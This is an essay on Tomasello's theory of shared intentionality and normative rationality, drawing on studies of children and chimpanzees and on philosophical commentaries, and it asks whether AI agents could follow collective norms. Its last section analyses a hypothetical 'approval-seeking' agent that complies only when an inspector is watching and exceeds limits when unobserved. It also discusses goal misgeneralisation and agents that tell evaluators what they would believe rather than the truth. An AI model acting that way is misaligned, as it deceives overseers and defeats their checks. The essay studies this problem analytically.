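Babies engage in much less joint activity with peers than with adults. In a commentary published with the 2005 article, Celia Brownell, Sara Nichols and Margarita Svetlova report that 12-month-olds who know each other look at or vocalise to one another less than once an hour. By 24 months they do so about once every five minutes, and cooperative play emerges only between 20 and 24 months. Adults may therefore be sustaining much of the early joint activity. A person who works smoothly with an AI agent could be doing the same, so a successful partnership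 is weak evidence about what the agent contributes.

Collective intentionality follows at about three years, when children begin to learn the social norms of their group. These norms put a new kind of pressure on the individual. When Nora rebukes Sam for leaving, she speaks as the partner he let down, but a passer-by who has never met either of them might also tell him that you don't walk away from a half-painted house. Satne describes someone who enforces a norm in this way as an emissary of the group, and the standard as "agent-neutral", because it doesn't depend on who applies it or to whom. Tomasello adds that such a standard involves judging how things would look to anyone who could be one of us, and that nobody arrives at it by adding up more and more people's perspectives.

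Satne doubts the first of these two steps. To grasp that Sam sees the wall differently from her, Nora apparently needs the idea of one wall that exists independently of how either of them sees it. But the account was meant to explain this kind of objective thought. Satne suggests starting instead from a primitive form of group life in which individuals conform, coordinate with those around them, and pick up on approval and disapproval without representing anyone's mental states. Tomasello answers that two people attending to the same thing are enough for a difference in perspective. He grants that the two forms may develop in parallel, but insists that children become skilful with single partners first, and that in groups they mostly act alongside one another or pair off.

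Satne's proposal would make the starting point easier for an AI system to reach. Training on human feedback already adjusts a model's behaviour in response to approval, but does not give it a partner with whom it shares a goal.

### The interdependence hypothesis

Tomasello argues that only humans took these steps because they came to depend on one another for survival. Perhaps because small game became scarce, early humans had to collaborate to get food, for instance by hunting large animals or driving predators off a carcass. Individuals who could form joint goals and share the food peacefully then did better than those who could not.

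A simple calculation shows how scarcity could have this effect. Suppose a hunter who works alone brings home 2,000 calories a day on average. Two hunters together can get 6,000 and split them evenly, but a hunter whose partner deserts gets nothing. If p is the chance that the partner stays, hunting together is better when

p × 3,000 > 2,000,

so the partner must be reliable more than two thirds of the time. If small game becomes so scarce that a lone hunter gets only 500 calories, hunting together pays whenever p is above one sixth. Nearly any partner is then worth having, and anyone whom others refuse as a partner is in serious trouble.

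The size of the prey may have mattered too. Tomasello welcomes a suggestion by Carel van Schaik and Judith Burkart that a single chimpanzee can eat a whole monkey, while no human could finish a large mammal before the meat spoiled. The hunter would have lost little by sharing it.

These points explain why cooperation would be beneficial, but a purely self-interested hunter could make the same calculation. The hypothesis also requires that joint goals worked better than shrewdly predicting what a partner would do, which is harder to establish from bones and stone tools. In another commentary on the 2005 article, the linguist Derek Bickerton asks which resources became scarce and what changed in the environment, and finds no fossil evidence for the scenario. He thinks that language came first and that language and shared intentionality then furthered each other's development.

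Moll (2016), in *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking*, argues that the story is circular, since it explains human cooperativeness by a pressure to cooperate. She also questions using living chimpanzees as stand-ins for the last common ancestor, because African apes have had at least six million years to evolve since then. That ancestor could have had an early form of shared intentionality that the apes later lost.

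Tomasello replies to the charge of circularity that apes already collaborate loosely, each pursuing its own goal. He argues that when conditions changed, this collaboration gave an advantage to individuals who happened to be better at forming joint goals, and their success created conditions that favoured further skills of the same kind. This reply avoids circularity because the early behaviour does not require the ability that evolves later, but it does not provide the evidence Bickerton requested.

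### Chimpanzees as partners

The hypothesis also requires that other apes lack joint goals. Tomasello and colleagues cite, among other comparisons, a 1995 study in which Carpenter and others observed 18-month-old children, chimpanzees and bonobos, each interacting with an adult human and some objects. All three species watched what the adult was doing. The children, however, spent far more time in joint attention, and their looks at the adult's face lasted almost twice as long on average as the apes'. The children also sometimes smiled. Tomasello and colleagues conclude that the apes were checking what the adult would do next, while the children were sharing their interest.

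How long an ape looks is an indirect measure of sharing, and the apes had a partner from another species. Tomasello mentions a more direct test in his 2018 reply, in which one partner gets its reward before the other. An individual with a joint goal should carry on until both have succeeded. In the experiments he describes, chimpanzees that had got what they wanted forgot about their partner. Chimpanzees that needed each other to obtain a reward also communicated very little.

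Evidence from the wild suggests the opposite. In his commentary on the 2005 article, the primatologist Christophe Boesch describes how chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast hunt monkeys. A driver pushes the monkeys slowly through the trees in one direction. Blockers climb up to stop them from scattering, a chaser runs after them, and an ambusher gets ahead of them to block their escape. Boesch reports that the chimpanzees performed these four roles in 77 per cent of 274 group hunts, and that individuals could switch roles during a hunt.

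Boesch's main argument concerns who gets the meat. Drivers make only 1 per cent of the captures and ambushers 11 per cent, while chimpanzees following on the ground make 81 per cent. Drivers receive about a third as much meat as the animal that makes the capture. If each hunter acted only for its own advantage, he argues, it would wait on the ground or take the ambusher's role, and group hunts would be rare. But the Taï chimpanzees hunt about 250 times a year.

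The figures do not rule out self-interest, however. Suppose a hunt succeeds 80 per cent of the time with a driver and 20 per cent without one, and that the captor gets 3 kilograms of meat and the driver 1. A chimpanzee that drives can expect 0.8 kilograms. If it waits on the ground and nobody else drives, it can expect only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 kilograms, even if it makes every capture, so a selfish hunter would do better to drive. Whether real hunts are like this depends on how often they succeed without a driver and how readily another chimpanzee would step in. Boesch's figures for captures and shares do not settle either question.

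Tomasello interprets chimpanzee hunts as parallel individual efforts. In the 2016 reply, he says each chimpanzee knows that all the others are trying to catch the monkey and that success depends on everyone's trying. Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, disputes this using Bratman's account. On her reading, hunters have individual intentions with meshing sub-plans. A chimpanzee might anticipate before the hunt that it will drive prey towards another member of the group. She acknowledges that this interpretation is very controversial. It goes beyond Boesch's observations, since he noted in 2005 that researchers had not yet seen chimpanzees explicitly plan a hunt together beforehand, as football players sometimes plan their moves.

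Tomasello and colleagues compared chimpanzee hunts to those of lions and wolves to argue that chimpanzee hunts need no shared intentions. Schuster (2005), in *Why not chimpanzees, lions, and hyenas too?*, draws the opposite conclusion and cites lion and hyena hunts as further evidence against human uniqueness. Well-coordinated roles are consistent with both views, so AI agents that divide up a job don't necessarily share intentions.

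The two sides also disagree about method. Boesch, in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, objects that most claims of human uniqueness rest on comparisons of white, middle-class Westerners with captive chimpanzees. Tomasello considers field observations an essential first step, but thinks that only experiments can decide between rival interpretations of them. He cites an experiment in which dominance and personal relationships largely determined how small and medium-sized groups of chimpanzees responded to collective action problems. He concedes that nearly all such experiments involve food, which may make chimpanzees less cooperative.

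In 2005 Tomasello and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which chimpanzees collaborated in different, complementary roles. But Kaufmann reports that a 2013 study by Alicia Melis and Tomasello found chimpanzees attending to a partner and showing some knowledge of the partner's role. Kaufmann infers that chimpanzees are limited more by motivation than by understanding. If she is right and chimpanzees meet Bratman's conditions, those conditions are not enough to produce norms, because a dominant chimpanzee still takes all the jointly earned food when it can.

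### Addition or transformation

Moll raises a different problem, about how shared intentionality relates to the abilities humans have in common with apes. On an additive account, humans reason about tools and objects much as apes do and have an extra set of social skills. On a transformative account, shared intentionality changes human thinking throughout, including the way a child deals with a physical problem on her own. Moll finds both accounts in Tomasello's 2014 book, where he traces important parts of human thinking to apes' individual problem-solving but also writes that shared intentionality "changed everything".

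Moll argues for transformation with a task that involves getting a peanut out of a narrow tube by adding water so that it floats up. Orangutans and chimpanzees can do this, while most children under six fail, which seems to suggest that shared intentionality plays no part in solving it. When Moll gave the task to four-year-olds, many of them turned to the adult for advice. Pilot data and parents' reports indicated that they were also reluctant to use water in case they spilled it. Only 8 per cent solved the problem unaided, but 67 per cent did when she gave them teaching cues.

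The jump from 8 to 67 per cent, which comes from a study Moll had not published, is consistent with both accounts. A child with ape-like physical reasoning and an added talent for learning from adults would improve in the same way. The worry about spilling is better evidence for Moll, because it suggests that a rule about water in the house shaped how children approached a problem they were supposed to solve alone. But the worry could be an added consideration that overrides the child's physical reasoning without changing it.

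Tomasello replies that he "could not agree more" that shared intentionality is transformative. He contrasts it with the specialised mental modules that some evolutionary psychologists propose, each with its own function. In *Shared intentionality*, Tomasello and Carpenter (2007) had already described social-cognitive skills as "transformed" by it. But he thinks it transforms how people handle physical objects only where other people play a part, directly or through something they have produced, such as language. Moll sets no such limit and denies that apes and children have the same kind of instrumental rationality at all.

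The additive account is more encouraging for AI, because developers could add a component for joint goals to an agent that already plans and checks its work. If Moll is right, the planning and checking would also have to change. Under Tomasello's qualification, language models are an unusual case, because they learn from one of the products he names but did not take part in the joint activities that, on his account, produced it.

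## Normative rationality and where it comes from

Normative rationality means regulating one's conduct by standards that one takes to bind oneself and others as members of a "we". It adds a sense of obligation to the kind of shared activity Bratman describes, in which people adjust to each other's plans. Without it, Nora and Sam could still paint their house together in this way, but neither would think that the other had to turn up on Wednesday.

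A standard regulates Nora's conduct only if it affects what she decides and how she corrects herself afterwards, so a rule she can merely recite doesn't count. It binds her only if she takes it to hold even when following it doesn't suit her. She takes it to bind her as a member of a "we" if she thinks it covers anyone in her position and that other members may hold her to it. A private resolution to run every morning lacks this last feature, because nobody else would have grounds to complain if she stayed in bed.

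### Predicting, conforming and preferring

Some mountain huts have no staff. Suppose that in one valley the rule is that whoever burns firewood in a hut must chop the same amount before leaving. Three other states of mind are easy to confuse with accepting this rule:

- Predicting approval: an anthropologist who studies the valley can forecast exactly who will praise or scold whom over firewood. She may still see no reason to pick up the axe herself.
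- Conforming to avoid sanctions: a hiker chops because the alpine club bans people who don't. If he notices that the visitors' register is missing, he leaves the shelf empty.
- Preferring what happens to be the norm: another hiker loves chopping wood. She would carry on if the valley abolished the rule, and she doesn't think that guests who leave without chopping have done anything wrong.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an attitude to rules that an outside observer can lack. Someone watching traffic from outside can treat a red light as a sign that cars will probably stop, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop. Hart calls the drivers' attitude the internal point of view. People take it towards a rule when they use the rule to guide their own conduct, criticise anyone who departs from it, including themselves, and regard that criticism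 as justified.

Hart doesn't require people who accept a rule to feel compelled by it or to approve of it morally. They may accept it out of habit, long-term interest or a wish to do as others do. A hiker may have adopted the valley's customs because she wanted friends there, but she still accepts the firewood rule if she now thinks she deserves criticism for leaving the shelf empty.

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms through two kinds of expectations. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. On her account, the valley has a social norm if enough hikers know the rule and prefer to follow it provided they have both expectations. A hiker who finds the shelf empty in hut after hut may stop chopping, even though she knows everyone still thinks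 people should.

Bicchieri also models the choice mathematically. In simplified form, the value of an action to a person is

U = m − k × L,

where m is her material gain, L is the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes anyone, and k is her sensitivity to the norm. Suppose that leaving without chopping saves a hiker effort worth 20 euros and costs the next party 30, and that complying has a value of 0. If k is 0.5, leaving is worth 20 − 15 = 5, so she leaves. If k is 1, it is worth 20 − 30 = −10, so she chops. The model predicts her behaviour without settling why k is high. She may be afraid of the other hikers, or she may think that the next party is entitled to the wood.

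Bicchieri's two expectations describe what a person must believe to follow a social norm. To accept the norm, she must also take Hart's internal point of view. The hiker accepts the firewood rule only if she thinks that she and the others are justified in what they expect of each other.

### A tourist, a spy and a member

Suppose a tourist, a spy and a woman who grew up in the valley all chop their wood according to a local rule. The tourist learned the rule from a guidebook and considers it a local peculiarity. The spy has lived in the valley for ten years under a false name and obeys every rule to avoid attention.

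They all behave the same way at the woodpile, and each can explain what the rule requires. When another guest leaves the shelf empty, only the tourist shrugs, because she thinks it is the locals' business. The spy scolds the guest because a local would. Protest is therefore evidence, but not proof, that someone accepts a norm, and the same goes for an AI agent that has learned to protest.

To tell the spy from the local woman, we have to look at situations where his cover is not at stake. On the night he flees the country, with snow falling on his tracks, he has no reason to chop wood. The local woman still has her usual reason, and even if she is too tired to do it, she would think she owed the next party something. The spy also treats a rebuke as a danger to manage, while the local woman considers whether she deserves it.

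The tourist may accept a wider norm than the firewood rule, namely that guests should respect their hosts' customs. She would then regard a villager's rebuke as fair, and the "we" to which her norm belongs would include travellers. The spy's attitude may also change. After ten years, he may be annoyed by an empty shelf even when he is alone. Conformity can gradually turn into acceptance, and there may be no particular day on which he became a member.

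### From a joint commitment to a group's norms

In *The moral psychology of obligation*, Tomasello sets out to explain two odd features of the sense of obligation. It has a coercive force ("I don't want to, but I have to"), whereas most motives draw us towards something. It also has a social structure. A person who breaks an obligation can expect protest, and she answers with an apology, an excuse or a justification. Tomasello derives both features in four steps.

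He begins with joint commitment. Two children who agree to play a game take on roles, as Nora and Sam did. As they play, they learn that the result depends on both of them and that a role has the same requirements for whoever takes it. Neither then has a basis for thinking she deserves more than the other. This insight does not yet give them a motive to share equally, since a child who has it may still want more than her share and take it.

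Evidence for this step comes from how children leave a shared game. Three-year-olds agreed to play a game with an adult, and the experimenters then lured them away with a more exciting one. Most of the children asked permission, apologised, said they were going, or hesitated and looked anxiously at the adult. They did none of this when they had been playing together without an agreement. Two-year-olds did not do this even after agreeing.

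The second step is self-regulation by the "we". The partners pursue their goal together and jointly hold each other to their roles, so each gives the partnership authority over "you" and "me". Tomasello writes this as "we > me" and distinguishes it from concern for reputation. A person who asks what "they" will think of her is being strategic and is prone to shame, while one who asks what "we" will think of her, in light of values she shares, is prone to guilt.

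Protest comes third. A child who objects when her partner stops pulling speaks for the partnership, and the partner can recognise the objection as legitimate because he helped create the authority behind it. The way children protest fits this interpretation. They say things like "One must pull on the rope", which applies to anyone in that role, and they don't protest if the partner fails out of ignorance. Once a child can anticipate such protests and apply them to herself, she has a sense of obligation.

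The last step extends this to a group. Tomasello treats a culture as one big collaboration, in which members depend on strangers to act as expected. Members therefore enforce norms even when they aren't directly involved, as the passer-by does when telling Sam not to walk away from a half-painted house. A child doesn't help make most of these norms, but Tomasello suggests that she accepts them because she identifies with the group and comes to see herself as a kind of co-author. The "we" here includes "anyone who would be one of us". In *Norms Require Not Just Technical Skill and Social Learning, but Real Cooperation* (2021), Tomasello describes the group as a set of ideal practices, so its standards are more than the sum of its members' preferences.

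In a commentary published with Tomasello's article, Michael Bratman questions the move from shared goals to obligations. A child rolling a ball back and forth with an adult might reason, "I intend that we play; for that, I need to give him the ball; so I will." Her shared intention regulates what she does, but she need not think she owes the adult anything. Bratman argues that the partners' assurances to each other add the obligation, and that people can give assurances, sincere or not, without collaborating.

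Tomasello replies that commitment comes in degrees. He cites an experiment modelled on the stag hunt, a game in which players can get the largest reward only by cooperating. While children were collecting small rewards, a large one appeared that a child could reach only with an adult's help. The adult looked excitedly at the child and then at the reward, but didn't propose anything. The children went for the large reward and quite often rebuked the adult if she slacked off. Children evidently don't need an explicit agreement before they rebuke a partner. But the excited look may itself be a form of assurance, so the experiment doesn't show that collaboration produces obligations without any assurance.

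### Experiments on protest and sharing

Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet, operated by a second experimenter, then asked to join in and made a mistake. In the control condition, the puppet performed the same action in a context where it wasn't a mistake. When the action was a mistake, children of both ages more often protested, criticised the puppet or taught it the right way to play. The three-year-olds did so more explicitly.

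The puppet's mistake did the children no harm, so they weren't defending their own interests. The control condition also rules out a simple dislike of the action. The children might still have been passing on what an adult had just taught them, but Tomasello cites later work that makes this less likely. In that work, children protested when someone broke a rule after agreeing to it, but not when someone who hadn't agreed to it did the same thing.

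In *The role of roles in uniquely human cognition and sociality* (2020), Tomasello describes a study of sharing by Katharina Hamann and colleagues (2011). Pairs of three-year-olds worked together for rewards, and one child ended up with three while the other got only one. The lucky child evened out the shares about three quarters of the time, but almost never did so when the rewards were a windfall that involved no collaboration. In the version for chimpanzees, the animal with more almost never shared, whether or not the pair had collaborated, even though it only had to let its partner reach the extra reward.

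The children handed over only enough to make the shares equal, and Tomasello takes this as a sign that they were applying a standard rather than simply feeling more generous towards a partner. A study of five-year-olds, who normally dislike getting less than their partners, strengthens his argument. If the children had agreed beforehand to divide the rewards by a fair procedure such as rolling a die, they were content even when they got less. A child who merely preferred equal shares would have been unhappy with the result.

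In another commentary on Tomasello's article, John Corbit and Chris Moore describe an experiment that complicates the explanation. Children aged three to five shared more with a partner after the two had achieved a concrete goal together, but not after they had just played a social game. It made no difference whether the rewards came from the joint work. If the children had thought only that both partners had earned the rewards, they would have had no reason to divide unrelated ones more evenly. The results suggest that working together changes how a child regards her partner, which fits Tomasello's emphasis on the "we". They also raise the question of why playing together doesn't have the same effect.

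Nearly all the detailed evidence on young children comes from Western, industrialised societies, and Tomasello accepts that he cannot claim his developmental account is universal until this changes.

### How far the "we" extends

Killen and Dahl (2020), in *The Moral Psychology of Obligation by Michael Tomasello*, argue that what a group thinks doesn't determine its members' moral judgements, and that people apply these judgements to members of other groups too. They therefore reject the idea that people have no obligations towards outsiders and no grounds for defying their own group, which would follow if obligations came from membership. Young children reject unfairness inside and outside their groups, and in Killen and Dahl's view they learn to do so through conflict and resistance as well as cooperation. Jeremy Carpendale and Charlie Lewis add, in a commentary published with Tomasello's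 article, that people sometimes feel obliged to disobey their culture's norms because they think the norms are wrong.

Tomasello reports that preschool children enforce conventional norms, such as how to play a game, only on members of their own group. But they object to anyone who harms a group member, whether or not the culprit belongs to the group. In another study, five-year-olds watched three other children treat a needy child callously, and many of them helped the child anyway. Tomasello concludes that the helpers were acting on their own moral identity rather than just conforming. But if the group in front of a child doesn't set the standard, she must be judging its behavior by the standard of some other "we", and the experiment doesn't identify which.

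Adults also seem to feel obligations towards complete strangers. In experiments that David Dunning, Detlef Fetchenhauer and Thomas Schlösser describe in their commentary, each participant receives 5 dollars and can keep it or pass it to a stranger whom they will never meet. If they pass it on, it grows to 20 dollars, and the stranger can keep everything or return 10. Participants on average put the chance of a return at 40 to 50 per cent. At 45 per cent, passing the money on is worth

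0.45 × 10 = 4.50 dollars,

which is less than the 5 they already have. Clear majorities pass it on nonetheless. On average, they report that trusting the stranger is more something they should do than something they want to do.

These participants have no joint goal with the stranger. Tomasello could answer that they and the stranger belong to the same society, or that their "we" includes everyone. He allows that some people come to see all of humanity as their moral community, and he doubts that we would owe invading Martians an apology for not cooperating with them. This answer is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If researchers assume a wider "we" whenever they find a wider obligation, no finding could count against the claim that obligations require a "we".

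### Darwall and the duty to keep agreements

Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher whose work Tomasello builds on, objects in his commentary that a "we" cannot create obligations just by making demands. Suppose three burglars agree that each will help to beat up any witness. When a witness appears, one of them refuses, and the other two protest that he gave his word. He may even feel guilty, but he has no obligation to help, because their demand is not justified. For Darwall, an agreement obligates people only because all moral agents are already required to keep agreements, other things being equal, and the parties cannot have created that requirement by agreeing to it.

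Darwall gives two further examples. It would be wrong to force someone to cooperate without their agreement, and this wrong can't depend on the demands of a partnership that doesn't exist yet. When children share equally, they probably haven't agreed in advance how to divide things. Darwall thinks that cooperation itself presupposes equal treatment. He also doubts that equality can rest on the partners' being equal causes of the result, since one may contribute more without deserving more respect.

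In his reply, Tomasello accepts an idealised "we" and points out that "anyone who would be one of us" already covers more than an actual group. But he rejects Darwall's claim that the sense of obligation is a sense of something non-psychological. He thinks it is a sense of what to do to fit partners' shared understanding of how someone in one's position should treat others. He also concedes that no explanation of obligation can tell us what we ought to do.

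Tomasello and Darwall are partly answering different questions. Tomasello wants to explain why the burglar feels guilty, which he can do without deciding whether the burglar owes anything. Darwall's objection shows that "legitimate" has two meanings in Tomasello's third step, since the burglars may regard their protest as legitimate even though it isn't. Normative rationality requires only that people take a standard to bind them, so a community with terrible norms can have it. An AI agent would therefore need more than normative rationality to do what is right.

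Cultures also differ in what they take agreements to require. In a commentary on Tomasello's article, Andrea Bender reports a comparison of conditional promises ("If you do this for me, I will do that for you") in Germany, China and Tonga. In Tonga, merely making such a promise put pressure on the listener to do the favour and left the speaker less obliged to keep his side. This suggests that children have to learn much of what a promise involves. It is not an argument against Darwall, who is concerned with what really binds people.

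### Birch on toolmaking

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of biology, thinks norms began with individual skill. A toolmaker who strikes flakes from a stone has to control her movements using an internal model of correct performance, and on his account this model was the first norm. Hand-axes were dangerous to make, so adults watched learners closely, anticipated their errors and corrected them with punishments less harmful than an injury. In doing so, they applied their internal standard to someone else's conduct. People later extended such standards to other activities, including dividing food, where following them showed that a person was a trustworthy partner.

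Tomasello replies that chimpanzees also guide skilled actions by an imagined result. A chimpanzee that cracks nuts with a stone listens to the sound to judge whether a nut needs another blow. It can fall short of its goal, but there is no norm beyond that goal. Birch's account relies on the motives of protecting relatives and managing reputation. Chimpanzees have these motives too, so Birch needs to explain why the same process didn't give them norms. Parents who taught only their own children would also have produced family customs rather than group-wide standards.

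The comparison with nut-cracking is less damaging than it looks, because Birch's explanation depends on a technique that was both hard to learn and dangerous to practise, and it is not clear that cracking nuts created the same need for teaching. Tomasello's last point is harder to answer. Birch can explain why a mother would correct her son's grip, but he needs something more to explain why she would correct a stranger's grip and why the stranger would think she had any right to do so.

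### Norms in other animals

Kristin Andrews and Evan Westra, philosophers who work on animal minds, object to defining norms in terms of human psychology. They propose looking for patterns of conformity that a community maintains socially, while leaving open which psychological processes are involved. Shared intentionality would then be one possible mechanism among others.

Chimpanzees provide the most discussed evidence. Females that move to a new group give up their old way of cracking nuts and adopt the local one, even where it is less efficient. In another study, chimpanzees looked longer at videos of infanticide than at videos of aggression towards adults. But the females may be copying influential members of the group, and the chimpanzees watching the videos may have been curious, since only one of them reliably showed signs of distress. Researchers who looked for bystanders punishing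 uncooperative chimpanzees saw bystanders intervene only 14 times in 175 observations, and 4 of those interventions were impartial.

How far the two sides disagree depends on how they define a norm. If a norm is any pattern that a community maintains socially, animals could well have norms, and Andrews and Westra are right that researchers should look for them. Tomasello's claim is about something narrower, the recognition that a rebuke is deserved. Like the tourist at the woodpile, the immigrant chimpanzee does what the locals do, but nothing in her behaviour so far shows that she would blame herself or anyone else for doing it differently.

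### Reasoning about what "we" ought to do

In a more detailed version of the evolutionary story, instrumental reasoning and shared intentionality changed together, each placing new demands on the other, so normative thinking need not have been added to ape reasoning that was already complete. An ape can in effect reason, "If I want x, I ought to do y." Early humans who could form shared goals could apply the same capacity to those goals and reason, "If we want x, we ought to do y."

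Three changes, all matters of degree, turn such a conclusion into a social norm. It becomes more general, applying for instance to everyone in the camp and not only to today's hunting party. It becomes intrinsically motivating, as people follow it for its own sake. People also develop corrective attitudes, becoming less willing to tolerate breaches. For example, a rule about sharing meat might start as a sensible policy that keeps a hunting party together and end as a standard whose breach angers even people who weren't hungry.

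The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that early hunters needed any of this. If they divided a carcass on the spot, each got an immediate return and had little reason to cheat, so ordinary self-interest would have kept them together. But cheating was not the only problem. Hunters without full language still had to settle whether to hunt or gather, whether to stand and fight a predator, and whether to save the carcass or an injured partner. A hunter who stood his ground alone could die, so each needed confidence that the others would stay, which shared goals would have provided. Shared goals would therefore have been useful before there were any cheats to punish. This explains coordination better than guilt, however, because hunters can rely on one another to stand firm without thinking that anyone who runs away deserves blame.

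### Origins and requirements

The evidence from children, chimpanzees and early hunters concerns how humans came to have norms. Even if human normative rationality grew out of shared intentionality, it does not follow that every agent with normative rationality must have acquired it that way. Similarly, most people learn their first language from their caregivers, but an adult can learn to speak a second one well from a textbook.

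By definition, an agent with normative rationality regards its standards as belonging to a "we", however it came to do so. Even if Birch were right about hand-axes, and Tomasello's history therefore wrong, the local woman would still accept the firewood rule as a member of her community. Tomasello could also be right about every step of human evolution without having shown that normative rationality can't arise another way.

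Tomasello holds that people recognise a claim as legitimate only when they and the person making it belong to the same social body. This describes what recognising a claim requires, not just how the ability developed, so an AI agent would presumably have to meet the same condition. He also traces the force of obligation to dependence on others, which began with the need for partners in getting food. Today, a person who lets her partners down risks her sense of who she is. A system that depends on nobody would not be under this pressure.

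The pressure explains why humans evolved to care about norms, but caring may not always feel like pressure. Emma Buchtel reports in her commentary that adults more influenced by Confucian cultures are more likely to associate an obligation to help with positive emotions and a sense of personal agency. Hart's internal point of view doesn't require any particular feeling.

As Tomasello summarises Darwall's view, a being can have moral obligations if it is a rational agent, can put itself in another's place, is capable of attitudes such as blame, and can regulate itself by its judgements about when such attitudes are warranted. Household pets and young infants don't qualify. These conditions don't include how a being acquired its abilities, so training would not disqualify an AI agent that really had them.

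Defending the stronger claim would require identifying an ability on this list that an agent can acquire only by depending on partners and being accountable to them. The best candidate is self-regulation in response to deserved blame. An agent with nothing at stake in any partnership might tell justified rebukes from unjustified ones perfectly and still be as unmoved by them as the anthropologist is by the valley's rule.

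## Whether a learned objective can track a collective standard

An agent cannot tell a justified rebuke from an unjustified one unless it knows what the group now expects, and groups change their minds. A sceptic can argue that AI agents will already fail at this point:

1. Training fixes an agent's objective on the basis of past signals, such as rewards and raters' choices.
2. A collective standard depends on what a group now holds its members to, which can change without any change in those signals.
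3. So the agent's objective matches the standard only by luck.

Suppose the members of an allotment association share a water tank, and each may take up to 100 litres a day. One member leaves the watering to an AI agent, whose developers trained it while that limit was in force. After a dry spring, the members begin to hold one another to 60 litres, and nobody retrains the agent. The sceptic thinks that if the agent now takes 60 litres, this can only be a coincidence.

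### Whether the premises support the conclusion

The premise about training has some basis in how developers build these systems. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) observes that machine learning has made AI systems much more flexible in how they learn and act, but the objective functions that drive this learning are still hard-coded and therefore brittle. The objective function is the formula developers write, which is distinct from the objective a model learns, but the learned objective will probably also stay fixed if the model's parameters stop changing after training.

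A fixed objective can require different behaviour at different times. Unlike "Take at most 100 litres", the objective "Take no more than the association allows" sets a new limit whenever the association does, even though its wording stays the same. Similarly, a driver who resolves to keep to the speed limit doesn't need a new resolution at every road sign.

The premise is right that collective standards can change quickly. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that norms can shift within a single episode of repeated interaction and differ greatly between groups. They conclude that a model's knowledge from pretraining cannot keep up. Groups also often enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, which give the offender little information about which rule she broke.

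However, a standard can hardly change without leaving some evidence. If the members now hold one another to 60 litres, some of them will take less, mention the new limit or object to a neighbour's full barrels. A limit that didn't affect what anyone did or said would not be the association's standard. The evidence comes after training and may be hard to interpret, but an agent in the garden could use it.

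The conclusion therefore doesn't follow. An agent could match the standard by design if its objective referred to the standard and it could read the evidence. To repair the argument, the sceptic has to add that developers can't reliably train an agent to have such an objective.

### Three agents with nearly the same score

Suppose training consists of 1,000 episodes, each a day of watering. Keeping to the limit earns 0.9, because the plants do well but could use more water. Exceeding it earns 0 if an inspector detects the breach and 1 otherwise. Inspectors would miss a breach in 20 of the episodes, and the agent can tell which ones, perhaps because the light on the water meter is off.

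Three agents might come out of this training. A fixed-list agent never takes more than 100 litres, because that is the rule on its list. A standard-following agent takes no more than the association currently allows. An approval-seeking agent avoids detected breaches and otherwise gives the plants all the water they can use. The first two keep to the limit in every episode, so each earns

1,000 × 0.9 = 900.

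The approval-seeking agent earns

980 × 0.9 + 20 × 1 = 902.

The reward cannot distinguish between the fixed-list and standard-following agents, and it favours the approval-seeking agent over both. If the limit then falls to 60 litres, and the two agents whose objectives depend on the current rule find out about it, they behave as follows:

| Agent | When an inspector is watching | When nobody is watching |
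|---|---|---|
| Fixed-list | Takes 100 litres, in breach of the new rule | Takes 100 litres, in breach of the new rule |
| Standard-following | Takes 60 litres | Takes 60 litres |
| Approval-seeking | Takes 60 litres | Takes 150 litres, as much as the plants can use |

The fixed-list agent has no harmful aim but breaks the rule every day, and anyone who reads the meter can see the problem. The approval-seeking agent adapts perfectly when inspected, so developers who tested it only on inspected days would mistake it for the standard-following agent.

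An advantage of 2 points in 900 is small, and a real training process might miss it, depending on how noisy the rewards are and which objective the network represents most easily. The developers could also make the inspections unpredictable. Exceeding the limit on any given day would then earn 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 on average, far less than 0.9, so the approval-seeking agent would always comply and earn 900 like the others. This removes its advantage but makes it harder to identify, because it would behave differently from the others only when it found a new sign that nobody was checking.

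### What a reward can and cannot settle

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a general proof of the problem with equal scores. Let S be the set of situations that come up in training, and let best(U, s) be the policies that score highest by goal U in situation s. Training is ambiguous between goals U and V if

best(U, s) = best(V, s) for every s in S.

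Suppose U and V lead to very different conduct in some situation outside S. Friedl and colleagues show that if a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may then produce one that pursues V in new situations, even though the developers rewarded U. In the garden example, U could be following the association's standard and V could be taking at most 100 litres. Every training episode took place under the old limit, so June lies outside S. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

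The paper's main results concern honesty. Developers ask an agent questions whose answers they can't always check, and an evaluator rewards the answers it believes. An honest agent reports its own best guess, while an "evaluation simulator" reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. Following a norm is not the same as being honest, but the first case has the same structure as the garden with predictable gaps in inspection, where approval-seeking wins by 902 to 900. The second has the same structure as the garden without those gaps, where all three agents tie.

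These proofs apply to training that scores agents only on their behaviour and doesn't favour any among equally capable ones. They show that a good score doesn't guarantee the right objective, but they don't show that training can't produce it. Developers might get further evidence by examining the network itself, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

Inferring a reward function from people's behaviour instead of writing one down doesn't avoid the difficulty. LaCroix notes that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and compares this to Ludwig Wittgenstein's problem about following rules. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2, does so correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. All his earlier answers fit both the teacher's rule and his own.

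The comparison with human teaching also counts against the sceptic. Adults who teach children a rule face the same problem of underdetermination, yet we don't conclude that a child who grasps the rule has been lucky. Underdetermination alone therefore doesn't set AI agents apart from people. But a teacher can correct a pupil who misapplies the rule, while a deployed agent may have no teacher or no way to learn from one.

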